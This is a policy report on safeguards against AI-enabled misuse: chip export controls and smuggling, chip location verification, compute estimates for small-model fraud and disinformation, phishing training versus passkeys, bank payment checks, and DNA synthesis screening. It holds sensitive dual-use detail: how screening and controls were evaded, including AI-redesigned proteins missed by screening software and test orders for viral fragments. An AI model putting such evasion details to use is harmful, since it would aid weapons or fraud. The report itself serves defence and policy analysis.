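The Megaspeed case shows how much these controls depend on the seller. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported on congressional questioning of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December. According to the Republican majority's summary, Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. A senior Democrat said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce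 Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the public account comes from unnamed officials, so that account does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law.

Buyers can also deceive a manufacturer by hiding who they are. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy from TSMC more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. The United States responded by requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully, a safeguard that again depends on diligence.

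Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators detect, and there is no official estimate of the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the bureau did not quantify the remote computing its new rule was meant to stop. SemiAnalysis estimates from its own data that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That is about a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The 2,107 servers in the Super Micro count would hold about 17,000 chips at eight per server, less than 2 percent of that number. SemiAnalysis's estimate could be badly wrong, but the true total could be many times the amount in court cases.

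As with banned accounts, a rising number of cases doesn't show that smuggling is increasing. The cases also don't measure any effect on misuse. The published records describe how diverted servers got to China, but not whether they were then used to train a model for designing weapons, used to recommend videos, or left in a warehouse.

### Verification built into the chip

A chip that could prove its location would make dummy servers and moved stickers much less useful. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some way to track advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves. The Super Micro case suggests how inspections and statements can fail, so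 only the signals would remove most of the need to rely on people's honesty.

One design uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip appear farther away. A slow reply doesn't prove that someone moved the chip, because network traffic can also cause delays. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from another machine near the server.

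The public dispute over whether this is practical relies mostly on claims by interested parties. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Neither statement includes engineering figures, such as how often the system would misjudge an honest owner's chip or how much it would cost to extract a key. In mid-November, the Senate was considering the bill and two others on chip security for its annual defense legislation.

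Even perfect location checks would leave other ways to get computing power, such as renting chips. The checks would have confirmed that INF Tech's rented chips were in Indonesia, where they were allowed to be. To detect misuse, a chip would have to report something about the computation itself, which is technically harder and a greater threat to customers' privacy. Requirements for new chips would do little about the millions already in use, unless manufacturers could add the feature through a software update.

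### How little computing some misuse needs

Many kinds of misuse need so few chips that these controls would never affect them. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing power needed for four campaigns modeled on real cases: a fraud using thousands of emails to a company's employees, a network of fake accounts posting political messages, a scam with live voice cloning, and the production of about 100,000 fake nude images. Puri, a researcher at RAND, measured how much computation small open-weight models used to produce text, images and speech, then varied assumptions such as the length of each message.

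Ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip that anyone can buy without an export license, were enough for any of the campaigns. Puri put their price at a few thousand dollars on eBay. At 16-bit precision, ten V100s have a total processing performance of about 20,000, and the threshold in the November rule is about 600 times as high.

The political campaign makes it easy to check the estimate. It copied a network that posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks around the Brexit referendum. Suppose each message is 100 tokens long, which makes 6.5 million tokens, and the misuser runs a model with 7 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 14 gigabytes. To write one message at a time, the chip has to read all of this from its memory for every token. A V100 reads about 900 gigabytes per second, which allows about 64 tokens per second:

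6,500,000 tokens ÷ 64 tokens per second ≈ 101,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

A single old chip could therefore write two weeks of messages in little more than a day. The largest models Puri considered, with 30 billion parameters, would need more than one V100 to hold them but would still finish the messages in about five days.

Puri also calculated that the computing for one academic experiment, predicting the structures of 559 proteins, could produce "hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content". Puri counted each token of text, each image and each word of cloned speech as a piece. The experiment took at most about 10¹⁸ operations. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 2 billion parameters could write up to 250 million tokens. That is 2.5 million messages of 100 tokens each, still enough for dozens of campaigns the size of the Brexit one. An image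 or a word of speech takes much more computing than a token, so the same amount of computing would produce far fewer.

Lowering the thresholds to catch such campaigns would affect many legitimate users. Puri concluded that all five ordinary uses in the study, including call-center transcription, needed more computing than any of the campaigns, but the study's figures don't support this. The Brexit-size campaign takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations with the 7-billion-parameter model, while Puri estimated that a day of email screening for a company with 1,000 employees takes no more than 10¹⁵. The protein experiment and the training of a recommendation system did need more than that campaign, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop them.

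The simulation measured computing but not whether campaigns would succeed, and Puri acknowledged that models this small might not be capable of carrying out every campaign. The evidence for their persuasiveness comes from separate experiments, such as one in which a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group. Small models have also been improving rapidly. Among more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard, the size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year, although some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

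### Slowing the most capable models

Supporters can reply that compute controls are meant to restrict who can build the most capable models, not to stop small frauds. The bureau stated this aim in its November rule, citing concerns including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. A delay could also reduce misuse by people the rule does not target. Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so anything that slows their training may delay when a misuser can download a model with a given ability. That would leave more time to prepare other defenses.

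A simple model shows how much time such a limit might buy. Suppose controls leave a developer with 1/k of the computing it would otherwise have, and the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. Then

delay in years = log k ÷ log g

If k and g are both 10, the delay is one year. If smuggling and rentals then double the developer's supply, k falls to 5 and the delay to about eight months. A control on the quantity of computing power can therefore still cause a delay when some gets through, whereas a misuser may need only one leaked copy of a model. The value of g is uncertain because Puri's tenfold figure is for the size of models, not the computing used to train them. A slower rate of improvement would make the delay longer. The calculation also assumes that nobody else releases a model with the same ability during the delay, and American companies publish open-weight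 models too.

Puri accepted that compute limits would help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous drones, but they would do less against a pathogen designed with modest computing power.

### The comparison with limiting energy

One of Haddon's ten strategies against injury was to reduce the amount of energy in a hazard, for instance by lowering the speed of cars. A car at 30 miles per hour has a quarter of the energy it has at 60, and its driver is much less likely to die in a crash. Lowering speeds works without anyone predicting which driver will crash. A cap on computing power similarly limits what anyone can do with AI, whatever their intentions, without anyone having to recognize a harmful request.

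The comparison with injury research fits the training of advanced models and large-scale operations best. It does not hold for fraud, where the damage depends on who believes the lie and what they control. A few seconds of cloned speech could cost a company millions, even though producing it takes little computing power. A large data center may be used only for something harmless, such as recommending products.

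Spreading a computation over time doesn't make it safer. Braking a car to a stop over 100 meters doesn't hurt the driver, though the same energy could kill in a collision. But ten chips running for ten days can do roughly the same work as a hundred chips running for one, so a patient misuser can make up for having few chips. A trained model also remains after the computing is finished, whereas the energy in a crash is used up.

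## Field trials and audits of defenses outside AI systems

Even a fraud that needs only one old chip must reach its victim, usually through an inbox, a phone line or a sign-in page. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defenses against misuse belong in systems like these. Most of these systems are older than modern AI, so researchers have had time to test their safeguards on real employees and orders.

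Phishing allows the closest comparison of the two kinds of protection because organizations use both against it. They train employees to recognize deceptive emails, and they adopt sign-in methods that still work when an employee is fooled.

### A trial of phishing training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center in California. Over eight months in 2023, the center sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees, using ten different messages. An employee failed by clicking the link.

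The center required every employee to take an online security course once a year. Most employees who clicked a simulated link also immediately saw a page that explained their mistake. Security companies call this embedded training. Four randomly chosen groups received different versions of the page, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just opened. A fifth group saw only an error message.

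The annual course made no measurable difference. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. The comparison was not randomized, but each employee's course date depended mostly on when the center had hired them, which should have little to do with how easily they are fooled.

Embedded training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The table shows four of the ten emails and the average for all ten.

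| Simulated email | Clicked, no training page | Clicked, average of the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The training prevented about one click in eight. The content of the email mattered far more, since employees were many times more likely to click on news about their vacation than on a request to update a password. An attacker who writes a slightly better message can easily cancel out the benefit of the training.

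An attacker may also need only one click. If 20 employees receive an average email and decide independently whether to click, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent without the training and 92 percent with it.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Most employees also received no training in a given month, because the page appeared only after they clicked. Yet 56 percent clicked at least once during the eight months, so avoiding one email did not mean a person would avoid later ones.

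Better training might do more. Among employees who received an interactive training page, those who had completed it at least once had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test. The employees who completed it may simply have been more careful. Ho and colleagues thought this was not the whole explanation, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. But finishing the interactive page required answering every question, which may have selected for more careful people than scrolling through a static page did.

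Earlier laboratory studies mostly found that phishing training helps, but they used volunteers, who in one study spent 15 minutes on the training. In a trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees at a company, those who received embedded training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who did not. In a later, smaller trial, the same team found that training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. Training may therefore act mainly as a reminder, and the television messages about seat belts showed that reminders can have little effect on people who have not asked for them.

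The control group in the hospital trial still had to take the annual course, so the trial did not test the effect of having no training. It also measured clicks, which do not always lead to a stolen password or other loss.

### An accidental test of an email filter

The trial also provided some evidence on filters. The center had to configure Microsoft's email system to let the simulated messages through. In two of the eight months, staff misconfigured it for part of the control group, and it quarantined nearly all of the messages. The researchers discarded those employees' data because most of them had never had a chance to click.

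The filter provided passive protection against the messages it caught, and it stopped a much larger share of messages than the training did. But this result probably overstates how well the filter works against criminals. The simulations came from a commercial training platform whose operators had no reason to evade the filter, whereas a criminal can keep changing a message until it gets through. Ho and colleagues cited a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was still the largest source of successful breaches, at 16 percent, after two decades of work on filters.

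### Sign-in methods that do not depend on spotting the fake

UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* lists two measures that the researchers considered better investments than training: two-factor authentication, which requires something in addition to a password, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Such a password manager protects users who don't notice that the address is wrong, although they can still copy and paste the password into the false site.

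Passkeys resist phishing and leave the user no password to paste. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, explains that each one uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The user keeps the private key on a phone or on a small device called a security key, and the website stores only the matching public key.

The best-known results come from companies that made such methods compulsory. According to the FIDO Alliance, none of Google's more than 85,000 employees have fallen for phishing on their work accounts since early 2017, after the company began requiring security keys. The record is striking, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison at a company with an excellent security team, and the FIDO Alliance, which is repeating the result, promotes the technology.

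According to the sign-in software company WorkOS, the same phishing campaign targeted Cloudflare and Twilio in 2022. It compromised Twilio but not Cloudflare, which required security keys and had disabled every other form of two-factor sign-in. Because both companies faced the same campaign, a weaker attack on Cloudflare is unlikely to explain the difference, but two companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

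These results are not directly comparable with those of the training trial, which measured clicks rather than stolen accounts. An employee with a security key may click just as often, but the key makes the click harmless if the link leads to a fake sign-in page. It does not help if the link installs malicious software or the email asks for a payment.

### Incomplete adoption and account recovery

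*The Password's Last Stand* (Watson, 2026) reported in May that 5 billion passkeys were in use, that 75 percent of people had enabled one on at least one account, and that 68 percent of organizations had introduced them for employees or were doing so. These figures exaggerate coverage, because someone with one passkey may still use passwords for dozens of other accounts. The relevant measure is the share of accounts that an attacker can't enter by a weaker method.

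Services often allow weaker ways to log in. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* describes services that let people create a passkey with only a password, and services that let users switch back to a less secure method, which a scammer can persuade them to do. Account recovery is another weak point. People lose phones and security keys, and a service that restores access after a few easy questions will also restore it to an impostor.

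In the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026), 89 percent of organizations were confident that they could restore access when an employee lost a passkey. Their confidence does not show that they would turn away an impostor. If recovery depends on a phone call, a help desk worker may have to recognize a cloned voice. The passkey has then shifted the job of spotting fakes from every employee to a few help desk workers, who are easier to train and supervise but can still make mistakes.

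Organizations in the survey also named old computer systems and limited budgets as barriers. Among US organizations that saw user behavior as a barrier, 43 percent reported active resistance. Leaving the choice to users would probably not work well either. In Yubico's *2025 Global State of Authentication Report* (2025), 41 percent of respondents considered codes sent by text message the most secure method, while 30 percent chose passkeys stored on a device. Yubico benefits from this conclusion because it sells security keys, but text message codes are easy to phish. A passkey is therefore reliable passive protection mainly when the service makes it the default and removes other ways to sign in.

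### Fake calls and fraudulent payments

Cloned voices and fake video are likely to be harder to recognize than phishing emails. A phishing email contains a link whose address an employee can check, and the attacker can't make that address exactly match the real one. The Singapore police listed signs of a fake video, such as lips out of step with the speech, but these are faults in the software. Developers have legitimate reasons to fix these faults, so advice to look for them will become less useful.

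Calling the person back on a known number works against even a perfect imitation. It still depends on behavior, since an employee has to remember to call and be willing to doubt a superior. But it depends on a habit rather than an ability to detect fakes, and a company can require the call for large payments.

If the deception succeeds, the bank may still be able to stop the payment or limit the loss. Three common safeguards differ in what the victim must do.

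| Safeguard | What the bank does | What the victim still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Payee-name check | Compares the name the customer entered with the name on the account | Heed the warning if they differ |
| Transfer delay | Holds a suspicious payment | Nothing at first, but may have to answer the bank's questions honestly |
| Reimbursement duty | Repays the victim | Report the fraud afterward |

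Like the seat belt buzzer, a payee-name check gives a warning that the customer can ignore. It also gives no warning if the scammer supplies the real name on the account and a plausible story. In the Singapore case, the finance director paid a local business account, and someone posing as a lawyer could have explained why the company's name was unfamiliar.

A delay could have helped him more, because he recognized the fraud the next day, when the scammers asked for more money. If the bank had held the first payment for two days, he might have canceled it, although the scammers might have waited for it to arrive before asking again. A delay is passive as long as the bank alone decides when to release the money. It becomes behavior-dependent if the bank calls the customer and releases the money as soon as the customer insists, because a scammer can coach the victim on what to say.

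The United Kingdom has required banks to refund many victims of such scams since October 2024. Refunds come after the theft, but they give banks more reason to invest in delays and close scammers' accounts. Refunds might also make some customers less careful, as risk compensation would predict, but few people would knowingly take part in a fraud because they expected a refund weeks later.

### How manufacturers check orders for DNA

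Manufacturers of synthetic DNA have much less financial reason to prevent misuse. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), whose authors work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds DNA screening, points out that the benefits of screening go mostly to other people. Misused DNA is also hard to trace to its maker. Yet a manufacturer is in a good position to stop a biological attack, because it knows who its customers are and what they order.

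Laboratories order DNA by sending a company the sequence of chemical letters they want. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks that responsible companies make. Software compares the sequence with databases of regulated pathogens. If it finds a dangerous match, called a sequence of concern, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Many customers do, including developers of vaccines and diagnostic tests.

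The second check resembles a bank's investigation of a customer. Staff may look up the customer's publications and employer, and check sanctions lists. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) lists some of the warning signs in US government guidance, such as an unclear identity, a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job, or an unusual delivery arrangement. A DNA manufacturer can hold an order until it has an answer, whereas a chatbot has to judge a user's purpose from a conversation within seconds.

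Sequence checks cost little because free software exists, but checking customers is more expensive. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical order for a whole gene costs between $70 and $210, so the saving could persuade smaller companies to screen.

Sequence screening software does well on clear cases. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, NIST researchers sent developers a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous, and every program caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, however, four screening systems gave the same answer on just over 80 percent of 1.1 million sequences. That collection included many harmless relatives of dangerous organisms,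 and the field had no agreed definition of what to flag, so some of the disagreement came from differing rules rather than the quality of the software.

### Test orders

Software tests cannot show whether a company uses the software or acts on a warning. To find out, auditors place orders under a cover story and see what arrives. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox virus's genome, which was delivered to a house in London.

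The largest published audit had a worse result. In a 2024 study described by Epstein and colleagues, Edison, Toner and Esvelt sent disguised orders related to the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 were willing to supply the DNA. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen both orders and customers.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew that the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This is a reasonable objection to using the result as a failure rate, because selling such DNA to a respected laboratory may be the right decision, so the audit reveals little about how the companies would have treated a stranger. But the objection does not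 address the risk that someone planning misuse could borrow or fake a respectable affiliation.

Other test orders came with weaker credentials. IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to its shared office without being asked any questions. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, cites tests in which several US companies were willing to send fragments of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses without checking the buyer. IFP also mentions three unpublished studies that found screening inadequate across the industry. The researchers kept them private to avoid directing misusers to companies with weak screening. That precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the numbers, and the people who describe the results also campaign for stricter rules.

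A successful test order shows that a gap exists, but not how often anyone exploits it. IFP knows of no case in which someone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The share of companies that fail also depends heavily on how convincing the auditors' story is.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software flags sequences that resemble known dangers, so it may miss a dangerous sequence that looks unfamiliar. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organizations published a test of this weakness in *Science*. They used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and submitted the resulting sequences to screening programs. Some programs missed redesigned sequences, but according to Epstein and colleagues, an updated version flagged all but 3 percent.

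The update was a success. The researchers found the problem before anyone is known to have exploited it, and developers could correct it in software. But the public benefits only if manufacturers install the new version, and a company that does not screen at all gains nothing from it.

The remaining 3 percent may also be less dangerous than it seems. Screening programs evaluate a sequence on a computer, but a redesigned protein can do harm only if it works in the real world. IFP notes that when researchers redesigned a few harmless proteins in a similar way and made them in a laboratory, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. But the AI design tools in the study dated from around 2023, and newer ones may be better at preserving function.

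### How much screening is enough

DNA screening is passive for the public, but a customer can choose among manufacturers, so the protection depends on how many of them screen.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, counted more than 700 known providers of synthetic nucleic acids worldwide and found that only a small fraction had screening practices that outsiders could identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. The market for whole genes is more concentrated, with about 200 companies, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

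IFP's authors worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity expert, to model how coverage affects a determined buyer. A simplified version shows the main result. Suppose the buyer chooses companies at random. The chance that one order succeeds is

s = 1 − coverage × efficacy

If a company blocks the order, the buyer gives up or is arrested with probability q, and otherwise tries again. The chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is then

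s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × q)

The table assumes that a company that screens catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. The values of q are invented.

| Companies that screen | Buyer succeeds if q = 10% | Buyer succeeds if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% |

When one company in five screens, the buyer nearly always succeeds. Higher coverage helps, as does anything that makes a blocked attempt risky, such as a report to the police. At 80 percent coverage, raising q from 10 to 50 percent reduces the buyer's chances more than getting the remaining companies to screen would. In IFP's own model, patchy screening likewise had little benefit, and results improved rapidly once coverage passed 50 to 60 percent. IFP set a target of more than 80 percent by 2030.

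All of these numbers apply only if the buyer can't tell which companies screen. IFP compares this hidden screening to LoJack, a concealed radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, but car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack became available because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. A buyer who can identify a company that does not screen will succeed even if every other company does. Voluntary screening is especially vulnerable to this because companies that screen have a commercial reason to advertise it.

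### The rules in December 2026

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and leaders of US DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an interest in safeguards that other industries pay for. The manufacturers' support is more informative because they would pay for the screening, though a rule would also stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping it.

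The US government had already tried to require screening for research it funds. A 2024 framework let companies declare their own compliance without an official test, and President Trump rescinded it in May 2025 before the requirement took full effect. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and check every order of at least 50 letters with software that NIST has tested. NIST will also send suppliers test orders, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

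The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorized. This builds the safeguard into the device, like an immobilizer in a car. However, Wang (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that the many machines already in use could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it.

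| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and the suppliers they use | In stages, with full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | All suppliers, under the Senate bill | Not yet law |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Addressed to all suppliers and users, as guidance | In use; the government has named mandatory screening a priority |
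| European Union | Biotech Act | Suppliers of DNA and benchtop machines | Proposed in December 2025; still under consideration in mid-2026 |

The largest gap in the US policy is that it does not cover privately funded purchases. A supplier with only private customers can continue without screening, and a misuser is unlikely to have federal funding. The policy can still reduce misuse if suppliers find it simpler to screen everyone, and a little evidence suggests that this happens. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants under the 2024 framework. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market could spread screening abroad in this way without a treaty.

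Certification may also make it easier to find companies that don't screen. Researchers need to know which suppliers they can use, so a misuser can probably find out too and order from other suppliers. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove this problem in the country that passed it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills for this purpose.

Enforcement is also uncertain. NIST's duties depend on available funding. Wang quoted Drew Endy of Stanford University, who doubted that the money would arrive in time but considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The economic evidence for a law in the United Kingdom is stronger. IFP cites an analysis which estimated that mandatory screening there would produce £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, mainly by preventing pandemics, though any such estimate depends on a guess about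 how likely a deliberate pandemic is.

### Which safeguards AI is likely to weaken

AI threatens phishing training more than it threatens passkeys, because the training relies on people noticing something wrong with a message. In the hospital trial, the most effective emails concerned matters that employees cared about, and AI makes it easy to write such a message for each person. A failure rate measured with ten standard emails in 2023 may therefore understate today's rate. More persuasive messages do not weaken a passkey, but attackers will put more effort into account recovery.

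DNA screening is more vulnerable because it has to recognize dangerous sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of checking whether it resembles a known threat, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Checks on the customer should remain effective for longer, since redesigning a protein does not give a buyer a laboratory or a publication record, although AI can help to forge evidence of both.

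Supporters of DNA screening are already less confident in it than they were. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening procedures may be inadequate without updates because of what AI agents can now do, and that checking only whole genes is no longer enough. Their admission carries some weight because all three work at Sentinel Bio, which has promoted screening for years. They still expect updated screening to work, but have begun to look for other points of control, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens.

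The number of people who might place a dangerous order could also grow. IFP describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially improve their performance on the full set of tasks, but those with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The result is reassuring only about those models, and AI companies have since released much more capable ones.

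An audit of screening can become outdated in the same way. The US policy calls for a review at least every four years, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative has suggested that a law require one every two years. The design tools in the *Science* study were about two years old when the study appeared, so even the shorter interval could leave a new weakness undiscovered for a long time unless NIST keeps testing between reviews.
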